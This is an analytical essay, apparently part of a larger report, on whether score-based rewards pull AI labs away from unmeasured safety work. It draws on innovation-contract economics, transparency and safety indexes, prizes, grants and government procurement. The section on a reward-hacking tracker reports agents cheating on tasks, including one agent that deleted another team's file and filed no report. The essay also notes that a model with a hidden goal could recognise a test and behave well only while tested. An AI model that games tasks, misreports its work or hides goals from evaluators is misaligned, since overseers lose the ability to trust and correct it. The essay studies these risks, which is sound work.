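*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses in each of two periods between a familiar method and an untried one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The untried method has a 40% chance of being good, and it succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 10% if it isn't. A worker who tries it in the first period has a 42% chance of succeeding. They keep using it if it works and go back to the familiar method if it doesn't, which gives them a 62% chance of succeeding in the second period.

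| Successes that earn a reward | Expected number, familiar method | Expected number, new method |
|---|---|---|
| First year only | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Both years | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Second year only | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Trying the new method is only slightly better overall. A worker rewarded for every success will choose the familiar method if the new one takes a little more effort or if they dislike risk. Rewarding success only in the second year makes exploring clearly worthwhile, because an early failure doesn't reduce the reward and what the worker learns from it is useful later.

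Manso concludes that a contract for innovation should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay for long-run success. Workers also need job security, prompt feedback and confidence that the employer will keep to the contract. He links this to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because rewarding familiar work draws effort away from exploration. His model adds time, so someone who does badly and then well should earn more than someone who does the reverse. A prize with a short deadline would do nearly the opposite, because it would pay only for early success.

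In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. The previous manager had left a letter recommending a recipe and a price that worked fairly well in the business district. Players could make small improvements to this plan or move the stand, which meant working out a new recipe. The most profitable place was by the school.

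| Contract | Players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but poor early profits end the game | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

Players who earned a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored a good deal, but less systematically than those paid for the last 10 rounds, and only 55% kept careful notes, compared with 82%. The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of delayed rewards. A lab would be making the same threat if it judged its hidden-goals team each quarter and closed the project after a bad quarter.

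The players were running an imaginary business for an hour. A study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked at working scientists, comparing researchers funded as individuals with researchers funded by project. Manso reports that long-term funding that tolerated early failure encouraged creative work. Ederer and Manso caution that studies of existing funding schemes can't always separate the effect of the scheme from other differences. For example, a funder that backs individuals may simply be good at choosing them.

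As in these cases, useful results in alignment research can take a long time, and many attempts lead nowhere. Marks estimates that building even one test model could take a researcher most of a year. In Wentworth's story, Alice leaves the field, but a funder who expected early failures might have persuaded her to stay and try a different idea.

The comparison with alignment research is weakest at the end of a project, because success in alignment is harder to judge. A lemonade seller eventually learns how much profit they made, and biologists can usually tell in time which discoveries mattered. A team that has spent five years studying hidden goals in models may have no such proof that its methods would work on the next model, so the lab may not know which long-term work to reward. Tolerance for failure could then protect a poor research programme as easily as a good one. Nobody has run a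 comparable experiment with alignment researchers.

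## How AI labs respond to benchmarks and public ratings

Nobody has randomly assigned safety rewards to AI labs, so evidence on premise 3, that rewards tied to scores are strong enough to move effort, has to come from watching what labs do when outsiders grade them. Two public ratings have run for several editions, which lets us compare the same companies over time. The raters pay the labs nothing, so the ratings can show whether labs respond to attention alone, as the clock assemblers in Fujian did, but they are weak evidence of how labs respond to customers' money.

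### A transparency score that rose and then fell

The older of the two ratings measures openness. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. A developer earns one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, such as the source of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the rating's three editions.

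| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports gains in every part of the index, using the same 100 indicators as the first edition. The rise looks like a strong response to that edition, though a change in how the researchers collected information may explain some of it. In 2023 they searched for what companies had already published, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report for publication, so a company could earn a point just by answering a question well enough.

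Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only four points higher than in 2023. This estimate is rough because the two editions covered different companies, but it suggests most of the rise came from disclosures companies made for the index.

Some of those disclosures were valuable. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Others merely clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. Both groups were publishing facts they already knew. This takes some effort, and one company declined to take part in 2025 because its team was too busy. But the work probably falls to lawyers and policy staff rather than the people who search models for hidden goals. The 2024 results are therefore very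 weak evidence that a rating can move research effort, though they are good evidence that it can change what labs publish.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and left only nine unchanged. They also stopped giving points for vague answers. Four companies entered the index for the first time, with an average score of 21.5. Among the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by only five or six points, about a third of the headline drop. Their scores moved in different directions, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Meta falling from 60 to 31.

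Some companies did become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't. Stanford CRFM, which publishes the rating, states on its website (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) that only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier. If a good score were very valuable to companies, more of them would presumably have agreed.

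In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared, partly because more open companies are more likely to volunteer. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as released code or a log of changes to the model, the volunteers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is much smaller, so much of the overall difference in scores probably comes from who wrote the reports.

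Companies could also respond to their first scores before publication. Scores then rose by 9.7 points on average, mostly because companies corrected or added to their disclosures. This increase made up nearly a quarter of the final average and took about two months, too little time for a company to change much about how it develops AI. IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. This resembles the exam technique that Kenyan teachers taught, although IBM also supplied the information.

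The index led to at least one disclosure that matters for safety. Most of the American companies had promised the US government to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were keeping this promise. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some of them because of the index.

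### Why the largest labs finish in the middle

Five of the companies in the 2025 index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. They all finished near the middle: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

If so, the reward works like the salesperson's quarterly quota. Raising a score from 15 to 35 would spare a lab some bad press, but raising it from 35 to 95 would bring hardly any more benefit. A lab would put effort into the rating until its score was respectable and then stop. A safety rating that worked this way could draw only limited effort from unmeasured work, because premise 3 would hold only for labs near the bottom.

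The five companies might also have ended up in the middle without aiming for it. AI developers face copyright lawsuits over training data and don't want rivals to learn how they build their models. The forum's members lose most of their points on these subjects. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets. Shared legal and commercial worries could therefore explain the similar scores. Wan and colleagues also considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but knew of no evidence that it does.

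The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build products on a model, so they have more reason than ordinary users to ask how it was made. This fits the idea that customers influence companies more than raters do. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. IBM may have scored well because it had fewer secrets to protect, since it put the cost of its model at about $10 million.

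Commercial rewards seem to affect which test results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their models were, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue. A company that doesn't publish risk results may still have run the tests, so these figures are better evidence about disclosure than about safety work.

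### Grades for openness and for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more directly. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts then graded the companies by domain, although not every expert graded every domain. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

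The information sharing domain includes publishing the instructions a company gives its model, signing voluntary codes and reporting serious incidents. The existential safety domain concerns extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The four indicators in this domain are a company's strategy, monitoring of the AI systems it uses internally, technical safety research and support for outside researchers.

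| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

Every company did better on information sharing, by more than a full letter grade on average. We would expect this if the index encouraged labs to raise their grades with the least effort. One of the ten information sharing indicators gives credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey. A one-letter improvement in any domain adds a sixth of a point to the overall score, whether the company earns it by publishing documents or by working out how to control an AI system more capable than its staff. On the index's website, the institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". The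 list includes easy steps, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, and harder ones, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI.

But the gap in a single set of grades doesn't show that crowding out has happened. Crowding out means that companies do less existential safety work than they would have without the rewards, and these companies might have received the same existential safety grades if nobody had ever rated their openness.

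The two domains also have different standards. To earn a B for existential safety, a company needs a strategy "likely to prevent catastrophic risks", which perhaps no lab could produce today, however many people it assigned to the problem. Publishing a model's instructions requires no scientific discovery. A lower grade for existential safety therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglected it to improve its other grade.

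The three labs with the best grades for information sharing also have the best grades for existential safety. This is weak evidence against the crowding-out argument, because if one came at the expense of the other, we might expect some labs to be good at only one. But labs that care more about safety, or have more money, may do more of both, and each could still have moved some effort towards the easier task.

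Existential safety is also partly measured, since it counts for a sixth of the score, but the index can't measure whether a lab's work in this domain would succeed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on practices that companies document may undervalue things like safety culture. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company with a poor strategy from one that discloses little. A lab that did excellent work on hidden goals and published none of it would get a bad grade, so the rating might encourage it to publish more without changing how much of this work it does.

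Changes between editions of the index suggest that a good grade is a weak incentive. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the winter 2025 edition, one improved its grade and four did worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits, even though safety frameworks count towards the grade. Some of the revised frameworks let a company consider its competitors' behaviour, which suggests that competition mattered more to these labs than a grade. Meta, the company that improved, had published a fuller safety framework, but it may have been responding to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

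### A new score for agents that cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its public tracker, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking by AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, and each agent attempts every version of a task five times. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

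OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs trained these models before the tracker was public, so the figures can't be a response to it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have reduced cheating because customers who use agents for real work don't want them to delete other people's files. The labs may also have used their own tests.

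Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so which lab built a model doesn't fully explain how often it cheats. Google may have worked harder to prevent cheating, or the more capable model may have had less need for shortcuts. If greater capability reduces cheating without special effort, the cheating rate has the same weakness as safety benchmarks whose scores rise with capability.

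The tracker rewards labs for making agents do what users intend, so that part of alignment work is now measured. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private, so labs can't train on them directly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that minor cheating is a warning about situations where more is at stake. That may well be true, but the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, since a model with one may recognise the test and avoid cheating.

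The first results will be more useful in a year or two. If cheating falls quickly at labs that did badly while their research on other alignment problems stagnates, the tracker may have drawn effort away from that research. If cheating falls and the other research also advances, the labs probably found extra people or learned something that helped with both.

### Choosing which result to publish

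Labs can also respond to a score by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site had let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

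Suppose a lab has 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each version's score by 10 points in either direction. The best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that submits one equally good model will get an accurate score on average, so it will appear about 20 points worse. The lab gains this advantage by choosing among many noisy scores. In practice, the versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead will be real.

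Chatbot Arena ranks models by user preference rather than safety, but a safety benchmark with the same rules would have the same weakness. Testing 27 versions also takes staff time and computing power. However, Singh and colleagues' evidence covers only scores and access to the ranking, so we can't tell from it what work the staff would otherwise have done.

Gray Swan reduces this problem by testing models after their release and publishing every result. Outsiders find it harder to check results that labs report themselves. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having already seen the answers.

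### Counting safety papers

Ratings and leaderboards show how labs respond to scores, but not what happens to the rest of their safety work. Published research is the most accessible record of that other work. For its index, the Future of Life Institute counted papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It started with a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled up to July 2025, then extended it to May 2026 and added more companies.

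| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The total rose from 22 in 2023 to 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, and would reach about 58 in 2026 if the early pace continued. So published safety research hasn't collapsed as ratings have multiplied. But while Anthropic produced more papers in 2025, the combined count from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta fell from 28 to 19. All four companies faced much the same public ratings, so the ratings alone can't explain the difference.

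The totals also combine measured work, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, which can improve a lab's rating, with unmeasured work, such as research on how to find hidden goals. If a lab moved five people from the second kind of work to the first, it might publish just as many papers. The count is also one of the index's indicators, so a lab could improve its record by splitting one large study into three small papers.

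In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by their approach to safety and considered what incentives companies had to pursue each approach. They identified three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect the incentives to improve much: multi-agent safety (which concerns groups of AI systems that interact), designing systems to be safe from the start, and model organisms of misalignment. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make untrustworthy in order to study them, as the hidden-goals team in the ten-person example does.

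Interest in model organisms has since grown. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's fellowship programme now covers them, and that researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor outsiders who work on them. No customer was paying for a score in this area, so the work must have had other support, which counts against premise 4. But mentoring outsiders costs a lab much less than a full research team, and the work might have grown faster if labs had faced less pressure to improve their scores.

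In a larger 2025 survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. They found that corporate research was concentrating more on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that arise in use, such as bias, were getting less attention. But "alignment" often includes teaching a model to follow instructions, which any company selling a chatbot would want to do anyway. The number of alignment papers could therefore rise even as work on hidden goals declined.

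### Why the cause is hard to identify

Published papers are a poor guide to how staff spend their time. A lab may keep safety research secret because publishing it would help attackers or competitors, and a team can spend a year on a project that leads to no paper. The 2025 transparency index had an indicator for how a company organises the employees who develop its main model, and only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned the point. Another indicator covered how a company divides computing power among its teams. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero in that part of the index. Anthropic later estimated that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week, which is a start, but the estimate doesn't separate measured from unmeasured work.

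When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their safety teams, Z.ai replied that it had at least ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing its model's refusals. This figure would be informative if the company reported it every year and also said how many people studied less visible risks.

Even good staffing records wouldn't provide a comparison group like the one Lu had for nursing homes, because every frontier lab can see a new leaderboard at the same time. If all the labs then changed their research, the cause could be the leaderboard, a new kind of model, a change in the law or a frightening incident.

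Suppose a lab's work on refusals doubles over two years while its work on hidden goals stays the same. Rewards for refusal scores could explain this, but so could several other things.

Labs may focus on refusals because they are more useful for products. A company whose chatbot explains how to build a bomb can expect lawsuits and bad publicity, with or without a benchmark. If this explains their focus, removing the leaderboard would change very little. Unmeasured work would be just as likely to be crowded out, since commercial usefulness is also a reward, but designing better scores wouldn't do much to protect it.

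Research on hidden goals may also be too difficult for additional people to help. If a lab has only two promising ideas, a third team may add nothing, and a sensible manager would assign new staff elsewhere. More funding would then produce few additional results, whereas it should help much more if rewards were the obstacle.

Researchers' tastes matter too. Many choose problems because they find them interesting or because their friends work on them. When a well-known researcher changes labs, their subject may move with them, which can noticeably change the output of a lab that publishes ten or twenty safety papers a year. To test this explanation, one could track whether individual researchers keep their subjects when they change employers.

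What researchers do after a benchmark saturates may be a better test of whether such rewards influence their choice of work. HarmBench, for example, is already saturated. If it had been keeping researchers on refusals, some of them should now be returning to other work. If they stay, either other rewards are keeping them there or HarmBench was never the reason. Labs could check this in their staffing records, but none has published the figures.

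## Prizes and procurement criteria for AI safety

A leaderboard can reward a lab for each extra point, while a prize sponsor announces in advance what result it wants and usually pays only the winner, after the work is done. Government purchasing has features of both, since a tender may give points for safety but only one bidder wins the contract.

### Who can afford to compete for a prize

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of success. A team that cares only about money and doesn't mind risk will attempt it for any prize above $1 million, if it has no rivals. A sponsor who offers that amount pays $100,000 on average, the same as a grant for the full cost. But with a prize, the team rather than the sponsor loses the $100,000 if the project fails. Few university groups or small nonprofits could take that risk, so prizes favour projects that someone else has already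 paid for and entrants with savings.

A sponsor can offer a prize without knowing which projects are promising. A team with a one in a hundred chance of success would need a prize of $10 million to justify spending $100,000 on a project, so it stays away if the prize is smaller. A grant-maker has to judge each team's chances from its proposal, and a team that already has its money may not work as hard.

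Prizes also favour work that judges can verify by the deadline. Judges can test a new defence against harmful requests by attacking it, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a commercial model is free of hidden goals. Economic theory therefore predicts that prizes will mostly attract measured work, or work that someone can quickly make measurable. Nobody has compared how alignment researchers respond to prizes and to grants.

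An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to an agreed standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Developers still bear the risk of failure, but several can earn money, and they earn more if more people want the product.

A government could similarly promise to buy audits from any company whose tool found 80% of the hidden goals planted in secret test models. Companies would then have a reason to build a tool that auditors could use every week, not just one that wins a single contest. But the 80% standard is still a score, and if planted goals differ too much from natural ones, the government would have committed to paying for audits that use the wrong tool.

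### What AI safety prizes pay for

SafeBench, the best-known prize in the field, rewarded people for creating safety benchmarks, not for scoring well on them. The Center for AI Safety opened the competition in March 2024. *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* listed three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, with submissions due eleven months later. The competition received nearly 100 entries, according to the center's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

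SafeBench's prize money came to only about $2,500 per entry. Marks estimated that one test model with a hidden objective would take eight or more person-months. At $10,000 a person-month, that would cost at least $80,000, so even a guaranteed first prize wouldn't cover it. SafeBench could therefore attract such work only from researchers who had other funding or would have done it anyway.

One of the first-prize winners was AgentDojo, which tests how useful and secure AI agents are under attack. Its developers had released it the year before, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). Another was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark described in Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Both may be valuable, but it is hard to know whether either was created because of the prize.

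The online list *Challenges or prizes related to top problems* gives six judging criteria for SafeBench. One was whether progress on the benchmark would be beneficial, which is close to what Baker's angle measures. Others, such as ease of evaluation and a working code implementation, favour properties that researchers already know how to test.

Entrants also risk the competition ending before they can submit their work. In an earlier competition, *Prizes for ML safety benchmark ideas*, the Center for AI Safety offered up to $500,000 in total and planned to accept entries until August 2023. A commenter on the announcement later reported that the competition had ended early, probably because its funding had been cut. A researcher who had already spent months on an entry would have had no chance of winning a prize for it.

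Amazon's 2025 tournament for university teams rewarded performance on safety measures. Some teams built bots that attacked AI coding models, and others defended the models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon used automated tools and human reviewers to evaluate them, and penalised defenders who blocked too many harmless requests. That penalty matters because a model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship, plus computing credits, so it didn't have to win to cover its costs.

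Bug bounties pay outsiders for each flaw they find and demonstrate. The platform huntr, for example, offers them for vulnerabilities in AI software. Two people who find different flaws can both earn money, so they take less risk than they would in a contest with one winner. Bounties can also uncover harmful requests that no benchmark includes, so a lab gains less by training only on the published ones.

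Bounties are likely to attract people to the kinds of flaw that labs already measure, because those flaws are easier to prove. A company can confirm a report of a harmful answer by repeating the request. A hidden goal is harder to demonstrate, because even if a bounty hunter finds a few suspicious answers, the company could reasonably reply that the model had misunderstood.

People don't always enter prize competitions mainly for the money. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) offered $5,000 for attacks on language models, and 320 participants submitted 42,329 of them, which works out to about 12 cents per attack. The participants must either have had other motives, such as learning, reputation or concern about the models, or have greatly overestimated their chances of winning.

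### Grants that pay before anyone knows the result

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), awards grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million, for research plans instead of finished results. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it, but none of these criteria is a safety score.

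More than 800 applicants competed in the first round of the Alignment Project. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The chance of success was slightly lower than in SafeBench, where eight of nearly 100 entries won. But most unsuccessful applicants had written only a short proposal, whereas unsuccessful SafeBench entrants had built a whole benchmark. Applicants who were shortlisted then spent about four weeks improving their plans with help from an assigned adviser.

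The fund still checks on progress, normally paying each month in arrears after the team submits a report based on agreed milestones. A team has to finance a month of work instead of an entire project, although even this could be difficult for a small organisation. Reviewers also ask for "clear, tangible outputs" and a realistic timetable. Those are reasonable requests from a public funder, but they might exclude someone like Wentworth's Alice, who has an important question and no idea how to answer it. The requirement to go beyond incremental improvements should help applicants like her.

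Several of the funded projects would be hard to score. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component checks another's hypotheses. LawZero trains the checker to be less inclined to pursue its own aims, partly to reduce the risk of hidden agendas. Another group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems.

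Grants can also pay for measurement, so a funder that prefers them hasn't necessarily decided to support unmeasured work. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up with over $10 million, chose a group of projects from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several that develop tests, including evaluations of AI agents' hacking abilities and of their potential to cause large-scale harm.

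These schemes mostly pay people outside the frontier labs, so they probably do little to change how labs divide their own staff. Labs do support some of them, including the Alignment Project, which received £5.6 million of its £27 million from OpenAI and has Anthropic and Microsoft as partners. Such support may preserve some research that labs neglect, but it could also make it easier for a lab to justify cutting its own team studying hidden goals.

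The funding may not last, either. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher planning five years of work on hidden goals could not easily rely on a single round of grants or a prize that the sponsor might cancel.

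### Quality that a contract can't specify

Governments spend most of their AI money on suppliers, not researchers. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why a supplier might neglect quality even if it fulfills its contract. They compare a private contractor with a public employee who runs the same service, such as a prison. The contract or job description covers the basic service but cannot list every situation that might arise.

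The manager can look for ways to cut costs, with effort *e*, or to improve quality, with effort *i*. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but reduces the value of the service by *b*(*e*). Improving quality adds *β*(*i*), after any extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a prime mark (′) means the gain or loss from one more unit. For society as a whole, the best choices satisfy

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1

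The contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs in any way the contract doesn't forbid, and it keeps all the savings. To be paid for a quality improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume they split the gain equally. The contractor's choices therefore satisfy

*c*′(*e*) = 1 and ½*β*′(*i*) = 1

The contractor ignores the damage to quality, *b*, so it cuts costs too much. It also does too little to improve quality. A public employee needs approval to cut costs or improve quality and gets only a share *λ*/2 of the net gain from each, where *λ* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller if the employee is easy to replace. The employee takes the damage from cost-cutting into account but has little reason to make either kind of change.

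Suppose a prison manager has two ideas, each requiring $1 million of effort. Hiring cheaper guards would save $3 million but do $2.5 million of harm. Better training would bring a net benefit of $3 million. In the table, *λ* = 0.5, so the employee gets a quarter of any net gain.

| Idea | Contractor receives | Employee receives | Net benefit to society after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper guards | $3 million | $0.125 million | −$0.5 million |
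| Better training | $1.5 million | $0.75 million | +$2 million |

The contractor carries out both ideas, because each brings in more than the $1 million it costs, while the employee carries out neither. Society gains $1.5 million from using the contractor, despite the cheaper guards. If nobody had thought of a better training programme, using the contractor would have cost society $0.5 million. Hart and colleagues similarly find that public provision is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either quality improvements matter little or public employees are nearly as motivated as contractors to make them.

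The damage occurs because saving money directly reduces quality, so it would happen even if premise 1 of the crowding-out argument, that measured and unmeasured work compete, were false. The two kinds of effort don't compete in Hart and colleagues' model, unlike in Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Hart and colleagues included competition in an earlier version but dropped it to simplify the results.

A lab with a fixed-price government contract is in a similar position. If the contract covers only speed, privacy and refusals, the lab can stop looking for hidden goals in its model, keep the savings and still meet every term. A government can't easily respond by building its own frontier model, so the more useful part of the theory is about who controls changes that the contract doesn't mention.

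The problem may be worse for hidden goals than for prisons. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see an improvement in quality, even though it couldn't prove it in court, so the contractor can negotiate a payment of half the improvement's value. An agency can't see whether a model has become less likely to hide a goal, so the lab might get nothing for that improvement. Hart and colleagues also argue that competition gives suppliers good incentives when customers can judge quality for themselves. Customers can't judge whether a model is hiding a goal, so competition between labs is a weak safeguard.

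### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Under American federal rules, agencies mostly ask suppliers for documents and reasonable procedures, and have so far put little weight on safety scores. The rules also define the problem narrowly. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there.

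The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, added its own terms in 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. The terms took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, although formal rulemaking still has to follow.

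| Requirement | Type | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report problems (OMB) | Documents and process | Agencies must always request them |
| Results of bias tests and benchmark scores (OMB) | Test results | If an agency decides it needs more information |
| Reasonable efforts to make answers accurate and objective (GSA) | Process | Throughout the contract |
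| Notice within seven days of changes that substantially weaken safeguards or accuracy (GSA) | Process | When such a change happens |
| Automated tests of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors (GSA) | Test results | If the government chooses to run them |

Model documentation often includes benchmark scores, and OMB's memo lets agencies use what suppliers disclose to compare bids, as long as the invitation to bid lists the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore reward safety scores, but the memo doesn't require it to. A separate policy could increase the role of scores. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) tells agencies to use "performance-based techniques", which generally means paying for results instead of prescribing methods.

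Hickok (2026) objected that OMB's memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves. A supplier that chooses its own tests can publish only the flattering results, much as companies could on Chatbot Arena. The GSA terms give the government the right to run its own tests, which should reduce this problem, especially if officials keep the questions secret.

The privacy group EPIC and its partners criticised a June draft of the GSA terms for requiring qualities such as objectivity without explaining how developers should measure them. The final version kept the word "objectivity". A vague requirement is unlikely to make a lab optimise for a particular metric, but it gives the lab little idea of what to improve. The GSA can also suspend a model at any time, so a cautious supplier might spend heavily on whatever it expects officials to test.

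Government buyers could discourage refusals. EPIC notes that the first draft would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", a requirement the GSA later removed. A supplier bound by that requirement might have had to answer some risky requests that HarmBench rewards models for refusing.

None of the requirements in the table mentions hidden goals. A lab that stopped auditing for them might not have to notify the GSA, because ending an audit doesn't in itself weaken the model's safeguards. For high-impact uses of AI, a different OMB memo, summarised in Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction*, requires tests before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight. These broader duties could reveal problems in a particular use, but they fall mainly on the agency.

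British and European purchasing guidance also focuses on process. British guidelines from 2020 advise officials to begin an impact assessment at the start of a purchase. The EU's voluntary model contract clauses, updated in 2025, set requirements for suppliers of high-risk systems on risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Officials can also require test results, but the guidance doesn't set one safety score that every supplier has to reach.

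The EU AI Act applies whether or not a government buys the model. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it gains a lot by meeting the standard and little by exceeding it. But the Act requires companies to address risks, not to reach a particular benchmark score. It could therefore protect some research on hidden goals if regulators insist on serious work to detect loss of control, though it will protect much less if they accept a well-written document instead.

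### An invented tender

Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100, with 20 points for safety, all based on a refusal benchmark. A lab has $1 million to spend on improving its bid. Refusal training would raise its benchmark score from 80% to 95%, adding 3 points to its bid. Spending the money on auditing the model for hidden goals would add no points.

The lab could also lower its price. Suppose price counts for 40 points, and each bidder's score is 40 times the lowest bid divided by its own. If the lab bids $20 million and its cheapest rival bids $19 million, the lab gets 38 points. Cutting its bid by $1 million would earn it the remaining 2.

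Now suppose the agency gives only 10 points to the benchmark and the other 10 to an expert review of how well each lab has looked for hidden goals. The experts score each lab out of 100, so each mark is worth a tenth of a point.

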